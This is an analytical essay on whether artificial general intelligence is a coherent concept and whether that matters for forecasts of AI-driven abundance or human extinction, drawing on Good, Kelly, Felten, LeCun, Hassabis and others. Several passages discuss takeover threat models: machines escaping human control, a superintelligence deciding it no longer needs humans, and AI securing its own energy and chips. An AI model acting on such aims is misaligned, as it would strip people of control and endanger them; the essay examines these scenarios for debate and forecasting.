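# Is AGI an Incoherent Concept, and Would That Refute Forecasts of AI Utopia and Catastrophe?

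## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). Companies such as OpenAI now treat AGI as the ultimate goal of their research. Some people expect it to end disease and scarcity, while others expect it, or the more powerful machines that would follow it, to end humanity. Some critics reply that both groups make the same mistake, because "general intelligence" does not name anything that a machine could have more or less of.

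In four steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. Forecasts of abundance from AI and forecasts of catastrophe from AI both rest on the idea of AGI.
2. AGI presupposes a general intelligence that engineers can scale up.
3. No such single quantity exists.
4. So neither kind of forecast has any content that could be true or false.

This is a reconstruction, since critics tend to make the steps separately. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the first in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, where they find AGI at the centre of the views of "doomers", of utopians, and even of those who expect AI to be a normal technology. The journalist Gideon Lichfield makes the second in a Taipei Times column (2025). He writes that most AI research treats intelligence as a more or less linear measure, on which machines reach the human level, then pass it, and then either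 destroy us or take care of all our needs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik makes the third, telling Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural". Brock (2026) is more cautious in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities, whatever it turns out to be.

Hardly anyone asserts the fourth step outright. Kevin Kelly comes closest in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), an essay directed at both fears of extinction and hopes that a superintelligence will solve our major problems. Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. But he also allows that the assumptions behind a machine takeover, though they lack evidence so far, might prove true one day, and a meaningless assumption could not prove true. Lichfield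 denies that there is any such thing as AGI, but he still takes seriously the prediction that software will put many people out of work and give frightening power to hackers and terrorists. The four-step argument's conclusion is therefore much stronger than what most critics of AGI believe.

### One scale for all minds

The second and third steps concern the single-scale view, which holds that minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the clearest account of this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, although they reject it. On this view, a chess program ranks below people despite beating them at chess, because it can do nothing else. AGI ranks at about the human level, and superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks, ranks well above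 it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that talk of explosive growth also depends on such a scale, because plotting an exponential curve of intelligence against time requires an ordering of minds for the vertical axis.

Some AI developers defend a version of the view. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They assume a continuum between the two, based on a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that averages performance over all computable tasks. They grant that a real system may have a jagged profile, superhuman at some things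 and subhuman at others.

An uneven profile of this kind makes "human-level" especially hard to define. If a machine proves theorems better than any mathematician but loses track of the characters in a long story, its overall rank depends on how much weight one gives each skill. "Superintelligent" is easier to define in this respect, because an AI system better than every person at every cognitive task would qualify under any weighting. But the usual definition says "virtually all" tasks, so some of the difficulty remains.

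### The common root of the hopeful and the fearful forecast

Both kinds of forecast go back to a passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design machines better than itself, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

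Good's paper expresses both the hope and the fear about an ultraintelligent machine. It opens by stating that human survival depends on building one early. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. Good later values the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", and adds that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant.

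Good later became pessimistic about ultraintelligent machines. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 to accompany an award. In it Good suspects that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction", because competition between nations will make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He doesn't revise the idea of ultraintelligence in the note. He had changed his view of whether people would stay in control, and that was enough to turn the hopeful forecast into the fearful one. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, at least as history, because the two forecasts did start from the same idea.

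It is less clear that Good's reasoning needs a single scale. His definition covers all intellectual activities, but his inference to an explosion depends on only one of them, the design of machines. He relies on a scale in a separate remark, where he says it is fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human attainments could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This assumes that general ability rises with expenditure, and a critic who denies that general ability exists can reasonably object to that assumption.

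Hanna and Bender (2025), who regard AGI as a vague term that serves the interests of technology companies, report a present-day version of each half of Good's thought in *The Myth of AGI*. The two make convenient test cases. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that autonomous AI scientists will help to cure cancer and eliminate all diseases within five to ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, fears that people will develop a superintelligence too quickly to control it, that it will realise it does not need them, and that humans will go extinct.

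In both cases the outcome is definite. Physicians could check in 2035 whether any diseases were left, and extinction is also clear-cut. If these forecasts use a disputed concept, they use it to explain what would cause the outcome. So a proof that AGI is incoherent would remove any AGI-dependent reason for believing that "all diseases will be gone by 2035", but the prediction would still be meaningful.

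### Three families of definition

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes how the definition of AGI has gradually narrowed. At first AGI meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. Then it meant one that could do what a person does at a computer, and more recently one that could do most of the economically valuable part of that work. Some researchers care less about what a system can already do than about how well it handles something new.

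Goldfeder and colleagues sort current definitions of AGI into three families and find fault with all of them. The table gives one example of each, from OpenAI's charter, a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, and François Chollet, the engineer who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests.

| Family | Example | What one would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | OpenAI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Performance against human workers, across most kinds of valuable work |
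| Human cognitive breadth | Hendrycks and colleagues: AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility and proficiency | Performance against an educated adult, across the range of mental abilities |
| Ability to learn new tasks | Chollet: a system that can efficiently acquire skills outside its training data | How efficiently the system picks up tasks it has not met before |

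These measurements can disagree, and people who look at the same systems reach opposite verdicts. Musser interviewed two of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, says a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire Internet first. The same test can also give different scores depending on the software used to run it. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent is placed in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and must work out the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved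 the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats such splits as a grave defect because a definition that returns both "yes" and "no" for the same system is worse than immature. This seems too quick. Three definitions that give three answers make "AGI" ambiguous, and a speaker can fix that by saying which definition they mean. Showing that each definition is defective on its own would take a further argument. None of the examples in the table mentions a single quantity of intelligence, either. The OpenAI definition awkwardly requires some way of deciding what counts as "most" valuable work, but a system could meet it with a collection of unrelated skills. The second step of the argument is therefore not true by definition.

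### Four charges that critics run together

The claim that AGI is a confused idea can mean at least four things, with very different implications for forecasts.

The claim that AGI is an incoherent concept can mean that the concept contradicts itself or picks out nothing. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" defines no coherent theoretical property, because people differ too much to serve as a standard and there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of time or tools. If this is right, a prediction about what happens "once AI reaches the human level" is as empty as one about what lies north of the North Pole. But the claim that AI will not reach the human level before 2050 is then empty too, so incoherence gives people who worry about extinction no reason to worry less. The argument also depends on a demanding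 standard of coherence. "Healthy" has no canonical formula either, yet doctors make true and false predictions about who will be healthy next year.

A milder complaint is that AGI is vague, with clear cases on either side and no sharp boundary between them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise this problem but distinguish it from one they consider deeper, that no unified phenomenon lies behind the word. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that people could usefully point at from a distance. Today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Vagueness mainly affects forecasts of timing, such as that AGI will come by 2030, because it makes them hard to score. A forecast of what some far more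 capable system would do can still make sense without a sharp boundary.

Calling AGI or superintelligence impossible is different from calling it incoherent, and the two claims are hard to hold together, since a person has to know what a thing would be in order to rule it out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues along the lines of impossibility. More computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and theorem proving, but most decisions concern societies, markets, weather and other systems whose behaviour is intrinsically uncertain, so computation alone is unlikely to confer near-omniscience. If the paper had shown that no superintelligence could exist, Yudkowsky's forecast would be false, which is far more reassuring than its being meaningless. But the paper argues only for a limit on foresight, and Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously,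 also state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The limit refutes a forecast only if the forecast requires a machine that can foresee nearly everything.

The last charge is that the term is useless. According to a Berkman Klein Center summary (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that the effects of AI will depend on its slow spread through society. Toner would drop the word and name the milestone that matters. Her suggestions include the full automation of AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI that can secure its own energy and chips, which could therefore do without people. Replacing the term doesn't change whether a forecast is true, but the forecaster has to restate it, and the new version may be easier or harder to doubt.

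Of the four charges, only incoherence could show that the forecasts have no content, and only for forecasts that cannot be restated without the concept of AGI. Two questions remain for the evidence to settle. One is whether the third step is true, that is, whether there is no single quantity of general intelligence in people, animals or machines. The other is whether the first step is true, or whether someone who had never heard of AGI could still have grounds to predict the end of disease, or of humanity, from what AI systems can do in a laboratory or on a computer network.

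## Conceptual arguments that general intelligence is not one thing

Several critics argue on conceptual grounds that intelligence could not be a single quantity. In a 2017 essay in The Technium, Kevin Kelly moves quickly from this claim to a much stronger one, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Much of the later debate is about whether the stronger claim follows.

### No ladder of minds

Kelly objects to a kind of graph that he finds in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The graph puts a small animal at the low end of a line and a genius near the high end, as if intelligence were loudness in decibels, and a reader can easily imagine the line continuing past the genius. Kelly compares this picture to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish led up to reptiles, then mammals, then humans. He prefers a chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas,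 which has the earliest life at the centre of a disk and every living species on its rim. Bacteria and cockroaches have as long a record of successful reproduction as people do, so on this chart no living species is more evolved than another. The analogy doesn't prove much about minds, because equally evolved species still differ in weight and speed, and they could differ in intelligence too.

Kelly's better argument is a challenge to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. He knows of no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Instead of a single scale, he describes a space of possible minds with a separate dimension for each type of cognition. Human thought occupies a corner of that space, not the centre,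 because it evolved for survival on one planet. Kelly allows that all these animals might share some general intelligence, but says nobody has a way to measure it. This part of his case is therefore empirical, and a good enough measurement could overturn it.

He then concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, although his own forecast depends on a very similar comparison. He expects future AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but adds that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to the industrial revolution, which after 200 years has produced machines that as a class outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything physical. Anyone can understand his prediction about AI and imagine it turning out false, so the opposite prediction, that one machine will do everything better than us, is also meaningful.

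Kelly's remaining claim is about engineering. He argues that a designer can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists, much as a Swiss Army knife does many things but none of them very well. Even if he is right, those specialists could be other machines. To be superintelligent, a machine would have to outperform people, and it could do that while still losing to a dedicated chess program at chess.

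### Better at everything, without a single scale

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered Kelly the same year in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Felten accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions, and takes no side in psychologists' dispute over whether human intelligence does. He rejects only the inference that comparisons of intelligence are therefore meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball, he notes, takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting hard. Yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten, because each beats him at all of these skills.

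A small example shows how much this reply establishes. Suppose three systems have taken tests of writing software, diagnosing illness and negotiating, each scored out of 100. The last three columns combine the scores with equal weights, with 60% of the weight on software, and with 60% on diagnosis (the other two abilities get 20% each).

| System | Software | Diagnosis | Negotiation | Equal weights | Mostly software | Mostly diagnosis |
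|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 74 | 54 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 70 | 66.7 | 60 | 72 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 89 | 85 |

Whether A or B is more intelligent overall depends on how the three abilities are weighted. B is slightly ahead if all three count equally, and A is well ahead if software counts most. C scores highest in every column, so it is ahead under any weights. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, with none negative and all adding up to 1, C's lead over A is 5w₁ + 45w₂ + 15w₃ and its lead over B is 45w₁ + 5w₂ + 5w₃. Both are always positive. A's lead over B is 40w₁ − 40w₂ − 10w₃, which can be positive or negative.

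Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, which ranks some pairs but not others. C dominates A and B because it scores higher on every test. This comparison depends only on who did better on each test, not on the size of the scores. If B is a person, we can truthfully say that C is better than this person at everything on the list without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. Kelly's inference that such comparisons are meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions therefore fails.

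A commenter on Felten's post objected to the comparison because we know the component skills of centre field and can measure them objectively, but we understand the components of intelligence less well. The objection has some force against comparing minds by their inner faculties, but less against comparing their performance on tasks. A tester can find out whether a machine diagnoses illness better than a physician without knowing which faculties either used, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

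Dominance ranks systems by general intelligence but doesn't measure how far apart they are. C is 5 points ahead of A in software and 45 ahead in diagnosis, but the table doesn't show how much more intelligent C is overall. So a forecast that general intelligence will double every year still has no scale to measure it on, and neither does Good's guess about the price of an ultraintelligent machine. The forecaster could instead draw a separate curve for each ability, and the curves might have quite different shapes.

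Dominance also fails if people keep even one advantage. If a machine had a 99% chance of beating people at each ability, independently of the others, its chance of beating them at all 100 abilities on a list would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For a list of 300, it would be about 5%. Real abilities are unlikely to be independent, and the chance is higher if they tend to go together, but a long enough list will probably contain something that people still do better.

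This is presumably why the usual definition of superintelligence covers only "virtually all" tasks, but whether a system meets that definition again depends on the weights. Suppose C scored 65 on negotiation, 5 points below B. It would still beat B at two abilities out of three. If a tester divided negotiation into ten kinds (buying a house, settling a strike, and so on) and B won at all ten, C would be ahead at only two abilities out of twelve, although neither system had changed.

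### No neutral set of weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this problem has no solution. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. By that definition, everything with a mind is limited. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail immediately in the deep sea or the Earth's crust. To get a single score for general intelligence, someone would have to sort all possible tasks into types, weight each type, test a system on every type and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if a "Model X" of this sort gave some system an intelligence of 3.56, there would always be a Model Y that was about as plausible and gave a very different number.

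The argument works against a single score, but it doesn't show that every comparison is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure of narrowness. People don't dominate a chess program, since it beats them at chess, but ranking the program above a person would require giving chess nearly all the weight, and nobody has a reason to do that. So even without dominance or a single scale, one system can rank above another under every weighting that a sensible person might choose. A system that beat people at virtually everything, and lost only at tasks that were minor on any reasonable view, would rank above people in this way. The forecaster would have to name those tasks and argue that they are minor.

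Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will develop in this way. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike those of typical people. Such an intelligence would sometimes make errors that few people would make, even in a field where it shows superhuman insight. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. They borrow part of this picture from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who writes of "savant systems" that surpass people at some things and fall far behind at others.

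Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example of strangeness is image-labeling software. A researcher can make the software give a photograph an absurd label by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see, so these mistakes follow a pattern, though not a human one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this finding against critics who take such failures as proof that the software never understood anything. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

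This leads them to warn sceptics about AI as well as its boosters. If all minds could be ranked on a single scale, one ridiculous mistake would be enough to place a system far below us. Without such a scale, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a language model has the wide range of abilities that might go with that score in a person. At best, the test tracks those abilities in humans. A sceptic who rejects the single scale because it makes machines look more capable than they are therefore can't also cite silly errors, as sceptics often do, to show that AI is far below us.

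The view that general intelligence is not one thing also has a worrying implication for forecasts of catastrophe. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to behave just like a normal human at some point before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard. If intelligence were a single scale, a machine would have to pass through the human level on its way up, and we might notice when it got there. But on the view Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend, a system could become extremely capable at many things without ever seeming human in its overall range.

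### Who chooses what counts

If no set of weights is neutral, somebody has to choose one. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that this choice always expresses values. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophical term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an action intelligent is describing it and also approving of it in some respect. "Health" and "well-being" are also thick concepts.

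Blili-Hamelin and colleagues look for the value judgements inside technical definitions of AGI. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" implies that other kinds of work matter less. A definition that covers only cognitive tasks ranks mental skills above physical ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" does not, because it requires a machine to make coffee in an average American home. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, they admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the two had implicitly decided those parts were less important.

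One must also choose whose intelligence to measure. Most tests examine one person or one model at a time, but Bostrom also speaks of the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and counts firms and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence. Many definitions treat intelligence purely as skill in reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Bostrom's example is a machine that tries to fill the world with paperclips. One could instead argue that such a machine is unintelligent because a truly intelligent agent would see that the goal was not worth pursuing.

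This last choice, to count good judgement about goals as part of intelligence, does not refute the kind of catastrophe forecast that the paperclip machine is often used to illustrate. Under that definition, a superintelligence would not destroy us to make paperclips. But someone could still build a machine that was very good at reaching goals and had no judgement about them, and it would be just as dangerous whatever we called its ability.

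A value-laden concept can still appear in statements that are true or false. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard the values in definitions of AGI as choices about which people can legitimately disagree, not as defects, and they want those choices made in the open. Once a forecaster has said which tasks count, whether a machine will outperform people at them is a question of fact. The criticism applies to forecasters who don't state their choice, or who present it as a scientific finding.

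*Unsocial Intelligence* also bears on whether forecasts of catastrophe need the idea of general intelligence. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Bostrom denies that human-level AI or superintelligence requires "general" intelligence, and leaves open what structure of abilities could match or outclass people. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him writing that machines will eventually far exceed biology "in general intelligence", and placing machines above and below a human baseline. Still, his definition of superintelligence mentions only how well a system performs across domains, so a bundle of separate skills could satisfy it.

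A year later, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made a practical version of the complaint in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which describes six traps that talk of AGI leads researchers into. One is the illusion of consensus, where people who use the same word believe they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", where researchers who promise a "general" system put off deciding what it should be able to do, much as programmers take shortcuts that they have to fix later. The paper lists eight meanings researchers have given to generality, including the variety of tasks a system can perform, its success on data unlike its training data, and whether its performance surprises people.

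The group considers the reply that the field merely needs a better definition of AGI, and admits that it can't rule out a successful one. It still prefers many specific goals to one grand goal, partly because words such as "intelligence" and "generality" let interested parties "loosely project utopian or dystopian characteristics onto AGI". This criticism applies to both kinds of forecast, and it is fair when a forecaster relies on the word "AGI" alone. But forecasters can also follow the group's advice to researchers and state specifically what they mean.

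### The charge that "general" just means "human"

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AGI fails as a goal even when its advocates define it carefully. Their first objection is that the usual reasons for calling human intelligence general are circular. People call it general either because an average educated adult can do a wide range of things or because humans can train for almost any speciality, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. In both cases, they say, people have picked the range of tasks by looking at what humans do, so it is no surprise that humans can cover it.

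The paper's main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, yet a programmer can now fairly easily write software that plays far better than he does. The paper argues that Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by human standards. It connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. Evolution made us good at what we needed for survival, and we mistake these skills for general intelligence because we don't notice what we can't do.

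The example shows that even the best human chess players are far from the limit of what is possible. Although it is offered as evidence against forecasts of superintelligence, it fits them better, because it leaves machines a lot of room to surpass us. Kelly had asked what evidence there was that humans are not already at the maximum of intelligence. For chess, Carlsen's results against computers are that evidence.

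Goldfeder and colleagues then set three conditions for a useful definition. It must be feasible, meaning that someone could in theory build what it describes; consistent, meaning that anything that meets it really is general; and assessable, meaning that there is a clear way to measure progress. They apply these conditions to well-known definitions, including one by Morris and colleagues, who proposed a set of "levels" of AGI.

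| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Condition it fails | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can | Consistent | Covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills over a scope of tasks | Consistent | Chollet admits that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense" |
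| Morris and colleagues: performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Feasible | Finite resources can't support direct performance on so much |
| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Feasible | The range includes every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Consistent; assessable | Covers only some tasks; the set of tasks to test keeps growing |

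OpenAI's definition has two faults in the table because the paper lists the same wording twice, once under OpenAI and once under Morris and colleagues, and assigns it a different fault each time. The paper does say that some definitions fail in more than one way.

Under these conditions, no definition with the word "general" in it could be both feasible and consistent. If it covers every possible task, it isn't feasible, because of the no-free-lunch theorem (a proof that no learning method is best for every problem) and because energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. If it covers fewer tasks, it isn't consistent, because it isn't truly general. But this argument depends on reading "general" as "universal", and we don't usually read it that way. A general store, for example, doesn't sell everything. If "general" can mean "very broad", the definitions by Hendrycks,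 Hassabis and Chollet are consistent. The objection to Morris and colleagues is similarly weak, because a wide range of tasks is not an infinite range.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the reply that this is only semantics. They answer that semantics matters a great deal when a field defines its final goal, because researchers with a wrong idea of generality will miss ways to reach the goal and be tempted to imitate humans. That may well be a good reason to choose a different research programme, but it doesn't tell us what would happen if somebody built a machine that met the supposedly inconsistent definition and could do pretty much any cognitive task that people can.

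### LeCun against Hassabis

The same issue caused a public quarrel in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence does not exist. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he argued that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He argued that people are terrible at chess because their memory is too small to explore the tree of possible moves. He also said that machines have long done calculus, which we think of as a uniquely intellectual task, but robots still can't do what any cat can. He called those who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional".

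Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system could in principle, with enough time, memory and data, learn anything computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He regards human brains and the large models behind today's AI products as approximate Turing machines. He accepted that Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, given his finite memory and limited time for each move, but found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

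Elon Musk posted that "Demis is right". According to Webull, LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is extremely inefficient at most computational problems under real constraints. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat this reply in their paper, though they call the brain's Turing completeness "far from an obvious fact". They write that people, with finite memory, time and attention, handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

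Hassabis and LeCun agree about most of the facts. Hassabis accepts that real minds specialise, and LeCun accepts that the brain could in theory compute anything. But each defends a sense of "general" that is of little use for forecasting. Hassabis's is too easy to satisfy, because a cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory would be about as general as a brain. LeCun's is too strict, because nobody would ever want to solve nearly all of the possible problems that people can't handle. Forecasters need to know how many of the tasks that matter one system could learn within a few years on an affordable budget, and neither definition measures this.

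Hassabis has the stronger argument on one point. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but people did not evolve to design airliners. If the range is wide enough to include that, then human adaptability extends far beyond the problems that shaped it, which is roughly what Hassabis means by general.

Hassabis and LeCun's expectations also differ less than the tone of their quarrel suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis, at Davos in January 2026, called the AI systems of the day "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and it grouped him with LeCun as doubting that large language models would lead there. LeCun hates the term AGI and prefers "advanced machine intelligence", but he thinks that machines can reach the human level and that this is desirable, as he explained in a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's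 Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*.

### What the replacement concedes

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. They define it as an intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

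This definition includes nearly everything that Good's intelligence explosion requires. Humans design machines, so a Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could learn to design them better than we can. The same is true of breaking into computer networks, persuading voters and developing drugs. In this respect the definition is stronger than OpenAI's, which requires only "most" economically valuable work.

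The paper does not require one system to master every human task at the same time. This does not make the concept less dangerous, because the owner of a machine that had specialised in proteins could run many copies and train each for a different job. The paper recommends building strong specialists and, where necessary, combining them into larger systems. It also allows that one AI could fold both proteins and laundry as well as the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. A well-coordinated collection of specialists can therefore do what a general system does. The paper's slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry is advice about design and does not limit what AI can do.

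The substitute shares some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. Speed of learning looks like a single quantity, but one system may learn languages faster and another may learn chess faster, so comparing them overall again requires weighting the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues say that testing skills one by one would never end, yet nobody can confirm that a machine could surpass humans at "any task" without testing it on a good sample of tasks. They also leave "utility" undefined, although it determines which tasks outside the human range count. Such gaps don't make their concept or AGI meaningless.

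LeCun had conceded more in an earlier post, quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, where he wrote that there was "no doubt" that AI systems would one day be more intelligent than humans in all the domains that humans can handle, and in others besides. This is dominance, as in the case of system C. It is compatible with his claim that general intelligence does not exist, since a machine can be better in every domain without having one underlying quantity that makes it so. Speaking to an audience, he also allowed for superintelligent systems "maybe in the lifetime of some people here", according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*.

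His reasons for not fearing these systems have nothing to do with incoherence. He thinks that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate. The smartest person in a company is often not the boss, and he expects people to design AI to resemble a brilliant employee who has no wish to take over. He also argues that AI won't have survival or reproduction as its main goal and won't compete with us for the same resources. Someone who expects catastrophe can dispute each of these claims, for example by arguing that companies may fail to give AI the motives they intended. Both sides would understand that disagreement, which is about how machines will behave.

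### A system without a scope

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres accept much of what other critics say about AGI but conclude that trying to build it is dangerous. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate systems with specific applications, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

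The argument rests on normal engineering practice, in which engineers specify what a product is for and the conditions it will operate under, then check that it works under those conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), who take up the point, explain that a developer who advertises a system for learning and acting in any environment has named no conditions. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's work, quotes their verdict that the quest for AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". Gebru and Torres want developers to build well-defined and well-scoped systems instead.

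Gebru and Torres describe the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, and say that talk of existential risk helps companies escape responsibility for harm they are already doing. Yet a writer on AI safety makes almost the same point about testing in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*. The writer once worked at an engineering firm where everyone knew exactly what each component should measure, how often and with how much error. A bridge designer likewise knows how far the bridge may sway under a given load. But nobody could write such a specification for an artificial Jeff Bezos, because the purpose of building one would be to have it work out what to do.

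The conclusion that such systems can't be tested goes a little too far. Testers who can't list everything a system should do can still list some things it must never do, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, and check for those. But that list will be incomplete. Strange intelligence makes this problem worse, because a system with an unfamiliar pattern of abilities may pass many tests and then fail at something no tester thought to include. So if AGI has no definite scope, developers have a reason to be more careful with the systems they build in pursuit of it.

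## What the mathematics of learning shows about generality

Some critics believe that mathematicians have proved general intelligence impossible. They usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also used against definitions of AGI that cover every possible task. The theorem is true, but it concerns an average over all possible problems, and in nearly all of these, what a learner has seen gives no clue about what it hasn't seen.

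### Every guessing rule has the same average

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that look for the best of a finite number of options by trying them one at a time. A "problem" is any assignment of values to the options, and an algorithm learns an option's value only by trying it. They counted only trials of new options and scored each algorithm only on the values it had found. They proved that any two algorithms then have the same average score over all possible problems.

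Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, write the theorem as an equation between counts. Let N(a, m, k) be the number of problems on which algorithm a has score k after m trials. For any two algorithms a and b, and any m and k,

N(a, m, k) = N(b, m, k).

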